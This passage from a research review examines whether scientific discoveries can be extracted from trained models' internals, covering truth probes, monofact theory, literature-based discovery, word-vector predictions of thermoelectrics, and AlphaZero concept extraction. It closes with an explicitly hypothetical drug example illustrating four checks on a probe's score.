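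*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, which can search the web and run simulations for up to eight hours before ranking experiments by their outcome, such as the yield of a reaction with 13 different additives. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The best of 13 set-ups, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 0.478 on 100 tasks from published papers. On another 16 tasks, based on unpublished laboratory results, 12 of the 13 set-ups did significantly better than chance. This is strong evidence that current models can predict measurements that no text states, though with the help of simulations.

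The models' rankings correlated at 0.52 with one another but at only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared, simple expectations that an outcome steadily rises or falls with some property. The consensus hypothesis predicts this pattern, because models that learned from the same literature would share its assumptions. Noise in the measurements could account for part of the gap, and the researchers chose many of the published tasks partly for their difficulty. Still, agreement between several models is poor evidence that a prediction is right.

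### Discoveries and false inventions

The BrainBench researchers suggest that a model's tendency to blend many sources, which makes it invent citations, may also help it predict new results. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. The theory starts from monofacts, the facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

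Suppose 1,000 documents state one fact each, and 200 of these facts are monofacts, meaning they appear in only one document. The monofact rate is μ = 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. The Good–Turing estimate, a classical statistical result, puts the chance that the next document states a previously unseen fact at about 20%. This is because if one document is removed at random, its fact is missing from the other 999 exactly when it is a monofact, which happens 20% of the time.

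A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this argument to show that calibrated models must produce falsehoods. They assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under this assumption no learning method could discover anything.

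Their own theory adds a frontier, a set of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. A new compound that resembles several known ones might belong to it, while a random string of elements would not. Given the data, each statement on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β. The discoveries and falsehoods that a model produces there must then satisfy

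α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected falsehoods ≤ β / (1 − β).

If half the candidates are true, α = β = 0.5, and the model makes one discovery per falsehood. If one in ten is true, it produces nine falsehoods per discovery. At a frontier where four in five are true, it makes four discoveries per falsehood, but those discoveries are closer to what the data already imply.

The monofact rate limits how many discoveries there can be in total. Apart from corrections that are small when the training set is large and possible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths,

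α(1 − ρ)(μ − ε) ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ β(μ + ε).

Here ε is the model's calibration error, and ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ = 0.2, α = β = 0.5, ρ = 0.4 and no calibration error, the bounds are 0.06 and 0.10. More monofacts raise both bounds but also allow more falsehoods.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on materials from a database as it stood in November 2024. They then tested the models on materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The models received the chemical elements, the desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. In this experiment, a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred once in the training set. The table shows how often the OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b,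 found the formula within 16 attempts.

| Share of monofacts in the training set | With the crystal structure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

In a second task, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would alter gene activity in three cell types by specified amounts. This task tested the models on randomly withheld examples instead of later ones. Discoveries again rose with the monofact rate in both models, whether they had one attempt or sixteen.

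Discoveries also rose with monofacts when the researchers fixed the number of different element combinations at 5,000, which suggests that more varied training data alone doesn't explain the trend. The trend disappeared when they trained for several passes over the same data, which increased calibration error most where monofacts were common, as the theory predicts.

The experiments support the direction of the effect better than the theory's exact account of it. With no monofacts in the added training data, the model still found 21.3% of the formulas, so most of its success had other sources, probably including its earlier training on vast amounts of text. The predicted link between discoveries and falsehoods held only for unseen materials from the 2024 database. On the 2025 materials, discoveries rose while falsehoods fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that their theorem concerns the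 distribution that produced the training data, and the later materials contained a rather different mix of elements.

The theory also implies that no probe, or other way of reading the model, can raise the probability that a candidate on the frontier is true, because that probability depends on the evidence in the training data. A truth direction could still help by identifying the most probable candidates. If the probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.8, choosing candidates from the top of the range instead of the bottom could yield four discoveries per falsehood instead of one discovery per four falsehoods. Scientists would have to run experiments to do better than that.

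### Reasoning to something new

This limit applies to facts that the data don't settle. A mathematical proof requires no new data, so a model can sometimes answer an open mathematical question by computation alone. GPT-1900's physics answers are weak evidence of this kind of reasoning, because leaked text and modern grading could explain them. Neither explanation applies to a result from October 2026.

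The result concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm would still need exponentially many steps on the hardest cases, at least 2^(δn) for some constant δ > 0. Much of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, relied on this assumption to show that many other problems have no fast solution.

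OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The exponent in 2^o(n) grows more slowly than *n*. If it were √n, for example, 10,000 variables would give an exponent of 100. Such an algorithm can still be too slow to use, and whether P equals NP remains an open question.

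A model's output can therefore overturn an assumption that its training text relied on. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only repeat what most people, or most experts, have written. Older theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" are still true, but they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard.

The refutation doesn't show that anyone could have read the answer from the activations beforehand. A model writes a proof in many steps, which can build on earlier ones, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof whatever the model's truth direction indicates. A model whose activations marked the hypothesis as true could still have found the algorithm, just as mathematicians sometimes refute a statement while trying to prove it.

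To show that a model already represented the answer, researchers would need a copy of the model saved before it worked on the problem, with training text that ended before October 2026. They would fit a truth direction on settled mathematics, then have the model read "There is a 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT" and its negation before it wrote anything. The statement should score as true under the truth hypothesis if the model had already worked out the answer, and as false under the expert version of the consensus hypothesis.

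A single statement would prove little, because random guessing would be right half the time. Researchers would need perhaps 20 conjectures that experts expected to be true, ten of them proved and ten disproved after the model's training text ended. The Jacobian conjecture in algebra is a candidate for the disproved group, since Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models contributed to a counterexample in 2026. A probe that followed expert opinion would mark all 20 as true and get ten right. Guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. As with old scientific theories, the researchers would have to match the two groups for how much doubt experts had expressed in print.

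Researchers could also repeat the reading while the model worked on the proof. If the score changed only after the model wrote the decisive step, the reasoning would have produced the knowledge. A flawed proof of the same length would be a useful control, because if it raised the score just as much, the score would reflect persuasive text.

A clear positive reading before the model does any reasoning would be surprising. The model processes a sentence in a fixed number of layers, which leaves little room to find a new algorithm. It might more plausibly give slightly lower scores to false conjectures, which would still help mathematicians decide which ones to try to refute.

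## Attempts to extract scientific findings from trained models

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up. He had read papers in one field that linked the syndrome to viscous blood, and papers in a separate field that reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. A scientist would hope to extract this kind of unstated connection from a text-trained model, although Swanson found his without a neural network.

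*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes a method in which the searcher picks a disease C and a possible treatment A that no paper mentions together. The searcher then looks for terms B, such as blood viscosity, that appear both in titles of papers about A and in titles of papers about C. Swanson used this method to connect magnesium with migraine.

A clinical trial soon gave the fish-oil idea some support. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and then exposed them to cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease. At a later visit, cold no longer caused an attack in 5 of the 11 patients with primary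 Raynaud's who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. The reported p-value for this difference is 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives about 0.12. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented an early report of the trial as support for the method.

Text statistics alone would hardly have led anyone to fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the many topics that share intermediate terms with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared terms and 1,512th by a more refined measure. The paper notes that Swanson hadn't searched in this open-ended way, so the discovery probably relied heavily on human judgement. According to Bekhuis, developers mostly tested later software by checking whether it could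 reproduce Swanson's discoveries. Bekhuis suggests limiting the software to literature from before a past date and checking whether it predicts other findings made later.

### Thermoelectric materials from word vectors

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained word vectors on about 3.3 million abstracts, treating chemical formulas as ordinary words. This let them compare a compound's vector with the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity.

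The researchers ranked compounds by this similarity and kept those that had never appeared in an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a closely related term. One highly ranked compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, tends to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", words also associated with thermoelectrics. The method resembles Swanson's but uses many intermediate terms at once.

They then repeated the procedure on 18 sets of abstracts with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018 and took the top 50 predictions from each. The top five for 2009 included CuGaTe₂. Other researchers reported it in 2012, and by 2019 it was among the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers reported two others as promising thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the prediction. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

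| Test | Result | Could researchers' attention alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone studies the material as a thermoelectric within five years | 8 times as likely as for a random unstudied material | Yes |
| The same, compared with random materials that have a band gap | 3 times as likely | Yes |
| Computed power factor, a component of thermoelectric performance | Average of 40.8 for the top ten, 11.5 for all candidates | Probably not |
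| Rank correlation with measured power factors of 83 materials | 0.59 | Partly, if papers had already singled out the best ones |

The hit rates measure what scientists chose to study. If a hit is a paper that discusses the material as a thermoelectric, then

P(hit) = P(someone tests the material) × P(a paper discusses it as a thermoelectric, given a test).

An eightfold increase could come entirely from the first factor, even if the predicted materials were no better than others. Tshitoyan and colleagues interpret the ranking as the likelihood that a compound will appear in an abstract with "thermoelectric", which is a prediction about what scientists will write. Some of the gain also comes from common knowledge in the field, since the two ratios imply that picking at random from materials with a band gap already raises the hit rate by a factor of about 2.7 (8/3).

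Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, found that information about the scientists predicts such hits better than the text does. They built a network of papers, authors, materials and properties, then simulated random walks through it. A walk might go from "thermoelectric" to a paper, then to one of its authors, then to another material that author had studied. For three kinds of energy-related material, predictions from these walks were on average about twice as precise as those from word vectors, although the method discarded nearly all the text. The author information doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a version that used only materials and properties also did much better than the word vectors.

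In their test on Covid-19 treatments, Sourati and Evans counted a predicted drug as a success if researchers began a clinical trial of it, whatever the trial found, so a success did not establish that the drug worked. Within a year, 36% to 38% of the predicted drugs had entered trials, compared with 10% of those predicted from text.

Another of their experiments provides better evidence that word vectors contain some chemistry. They combined the vectors' similarity scores with a measure of how far a material was from the researchers who study the property. They could then favour "alien" candidates, which looked plausible from the text but which few specialists were likely to think of. As they strengthened this preference, the share of candidates that scientists later studied fell sharply. The candidates' scores from physical theory and similar models fell only when the preference was much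 stronger, and for thermoelectrics they rose at first. If similarity between vectors reflected only researchers' attention, favouring materials far from those researchers should have removed the useful signal too.

These theoretical scores are an imperfect standard because they come from scientists' models, and the computed power factors that Tshitoyan and colleagues used had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with measured values. The word vectors probably reflect both chemistry and which materials researchers tend to pay attention to. The dated predictions can't show how much each contributes, because researchers have to notice a material before they can report on it.

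### Few attempts on language-model internals

There have been few attempts to find new science inside language models trained on human prose. No published attempt appears to have taken a new claim from a model's activations and confirmed it by experiment.

Most related work looks for knowledge that people already have. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models' activations often contain more correct facts than their answers do. In some cases the correct answer ranked highest internally, but the model consistently failed to give it. Reading activations is useful for retrieving facts, but the researchers could recognise the right answers only because someone already knew them.

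Other projects use language models to read documents. Sharkey and colleagues mention one in which a model turned psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, and researchers used the graph to predict missing links and generate hypotheses. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, cites a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues that extracts hypotheses from large collections of text using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. These projects may lead to discoveries, but they don't test whether a truth direction is right on questions the literature doesn't cover or gets wrong.

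### Models trained on games and measurements

Microscope AI is the proposal to learn from a model's internals. The best evidence for it comes from models that didn't learn from prose, such as the self-taught chess program AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internals for ideas that people could learn.

They started with positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. For each idea, they looked for a direction *v* in the activations that separated the preferred line from the rejected ones:

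minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step.

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are activations from the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Keeping this sum small makes most entries zero, which favours simple concepts.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared activations from AlphaZero's games with those from games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

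Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have other causes. The teaching also sometimes failed. Before the lesson, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle, which improved the position instead of winning back a pawn, but after the lesson the same player rejected its move in another puzzle based on that concept. Still, the grandmasters described some of the ideas as new. Schut and colleagues also suggest that a line in which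 AlphaZero gives up its queen for a better position may be new.

Models trained on biological measurements have a more mixed record. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, studied Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Pleiades could recognise Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood, and Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on patterns in the fragments' lengths. A simple classifier that used only fragment length reached an AUC of 0.78. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire says that the classifier also worked on an independent group of patients, and calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks.

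The finding has a plausible biological basis. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, explains that fragment patterns reflect how cells die and how DNA is packed inside them. But Pleiades needed examples labelled as Alzheimer's or not, and those labels presumably came from doctors' diagnoses. If the diagnoses share a mistake, the model could learn it, even though the DNA measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion.

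Two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT, seem to have learned which genes are active together much better than which genes control others. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found features that correspond to known pathways and protein interactions. But even with data from several tissues, a test for regulatory knowledge succeeded for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared the models' internal connections with experiments that turn down individual genes. The connections predicted the right direction of change 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

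*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a structure inside scGPT that follows the development of blood cells, and an algorithm extracted from the model that sorts the cells by type. A simplified version of the algorithm is less accurate but easier to understand, because four components account for most of its performance. Biologists already know a lot about blood cell development, so this result mainly shows that researchers can extract a working method from a model.

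*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews results of this kind and objects that interpretability is about "the model, not the world". It argues that training has to encourage a model to learn reusable mechanisms, because nobody can extract a mechanism that the model never learned. McCormick points out that many different mechanisms can produce the same measurements, so a model that predicts those measurements well may have learned any of them.

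AlphaZero shows that a network can hold useful knowledge that experts lack, and that people can extract and learn some of it. But it doesn't show that human belief is what prevents the same success with language models, because AlphaZero differs from them in other ways too. It could try a move and see what happened, the rules of chess determined the result of every game, and its victories showed that it had superhuman skill before anyone studied its internals.

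Chess would allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers could train one network on records of human games, a second on records of AlphaZero's games, and a third through self-play, then extract concepts from all three with the same method. Differences between the first two would reflect whose games they learned from, while differences between the second and third would show how much a network gains from trying moves itself.

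### Four kinds of target

How much a scientist could learn from a language model's internals depends on how the fact relates to the training text.

| Target | What a reading could add | How belief could pass for discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A fact stated in the corpus | A fact that the model fails to mention, or that specialists have overlooked | A forgotten myth looks like a forgotten fact |
| A fact scattered across the corpus | A connection that nobody has drawn | Two topics merely sound related to people in the field |
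| An error that writers share | A conflict between the accepted claim and other evidence | The truth reading agrees with the error |
| A fact that no text bears on | Nothing, unless computation alone can settle it | A guess by analogy gets a high score |

For a stated fact, the reading is most useful for finding the document that states it. Once scientists know what to look for, they can find the original paper and judge its evidence directly. If they find no document, the claim belongs in one of the other rows.

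A scientist can check the parts of a scattered fact one by one. In the fish-oil case, the parts are whether Raynaud's patients have more viscous blood and whether fish oil makes blood less viscous. If the model gives the conclusion a high score but nobody can find intermediate facts that support it, the score may reflect only similar vocabulary. A low score doesn't rule out a real connection, since Abreu and colleagues found that a small model often failed to combine two facts until it wrote down the intermediate step.

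Shared errors are harder to expose because the evidence in the text often fits them. In McCormick's example, foul air went along with disease and cleaning up cities often improved health, so nineteenth-century observations fitted both the miasma theory and the germ theory. More observations of the same kind might not have settled which was right. New evidence that separated bad smells from exposure to microbes helped. If a model's training text already holds some evidence of this kind, a scientist would do better to check how the model represents a theory's consequences than to ask whether the theory is true. If the model represents several consequences as false but the theory as true, the conflict suggests an experiment.

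A model may give a firm answer about a fact that no text bears on, because a new claim often resembles familiar ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that discoveries and falsehoods both come from statements the model has not seen.

A scientist can't tell from the score alone whether a fact is unrecorded or recorded in scattered places. The following checks help show whether a high score reflects evidence or only what people in the field would find believable.

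### Four checks on one hypothetical claim

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to score 10,000 combinations of drugs and diseases, and the statement "Tavolol prevents cluster headaches" gets 0.82. Tavolol is an invented blood-pressure drug, and all the numbers in this example are invented too. No paper in the training text mentions the drug together with cluster headaches.

**Crossing truth with belief.** The researcher collects claims about other treatments that clinical trials settled after the model's training text ended. Surveys or reviews from before the trials show whether specialists believed each claim. The probe gives these average scores:

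| | Specialists believed it | Specialists doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials later confirmed it | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Trials later refuted it | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The probe's score depends on both truth and belief, but more on belief. On average, truth raises the score by 0.30 (0.20 among believed claims and 0.40 among doubted ones), while belief raises it by 0.45 (0.35 among true claims and 0.55 among false ones). Tavolol's score of 0.82 falls between the scores of the two groups of claims that specialists believed, so the claim about Tavolol could be true, or false but believable.

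Familiar facts and obvious falsehoods would have filled only the top-left and bottom-right cells.

The researcher compares the score with corpus frequency. The claim never appears in the corpus, but related statements do, so the researcher counts how often papers recommend tavolol for other headaches and how often they recommend similar drugs for cluster headaches. A formula fitted to all 10,000 combinations predicts a score of 0.60 for tavolol from these counts, with a typical error of 0.10. The actual score is 0.22 higher, or 2.2 times the typical error.

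If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 1.4% of combinations will exceed their predicted scores by at least that much. A search of 10,000 combinations would therefore produce about 140 of them, and the researcher noticed tavolol because it was one. The same excess would be more convincing if a doctor had named the drug before anyone saw the scores.

The researcher now trains a second probe to predict whether specialists believe a statement. Half of the believed statements and half of the disbelieved statements in its training data are true, so a statement's truth doesn't help predict whether specialists believe it. The two groups also cover the same subjects in similar wording. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't match subjects and wording this way when they trained a probe for what a historical figure would endorse, so it may have learned to tell old theories from invented events.

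The tavolol claim scores 0.78 on the belief probe. No specialist has considered the claim, so a probe that measured only existing opinions should have scored it near 0.5. The high score suggests that the model represents the claim as something specialists would readily accept. Other claims with a belief score of about 0.78 have an average truth score of 0.76, which is 0.06 below tavolol's. Adjusting for believability therefore removes most of the excess of tavolol's truth score over the frequency-based prediction.

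If the two probes match, the truth probe has added little to specialists' judgement. The claim may still be true, since specialists often have good reasons for what they find believable.

**Testing the method on a model with an earlier cutoff.** The researcher next takes a similar model whose training text ends ten years earlier, fits both probes again, and scores claims that were untested at that date. Trials have since settled 200 of these claims, and 20 (10%) were true.

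Forty of the 200 tested claims have truth and belief scores about as high as tavolol's, and 8 of these are true. Another 40 have equally high belief scores but lower truth scores, and 6 of these are true. Tavolol's chance of working is therefore about one in five, twice the average for all 200. But the difference between 8 and 6 is far too small to show that the truth probe improved the estimate.

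The researcher has to count only successful trials, because counting every trial that someone started would repeat the problem with the Covid-19 predictions. The 200 claims are also a biased sample, because doctors tend to test ideas they already find plausible. Running new trials on a few randomly chosen claims would reduce this bias. Retraining is also a practical obstacle, since training even a few large language models with different cutoffs would cost far more than the 18 sets of word vectors that Tshitoyan and colleagues trained.

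After all four checks, tavolol is a reasonable candidate for a trial, mainly because it resembles ideas that specialists already take seriously. A claim with a truth score of 0.82 and a belief score of 0.30 would be more interesting. If 16 of 40 such claims from the older model had later proved true, the truth probe would have found something that specialists had missed, and a laboratory should test claims of this kind first.
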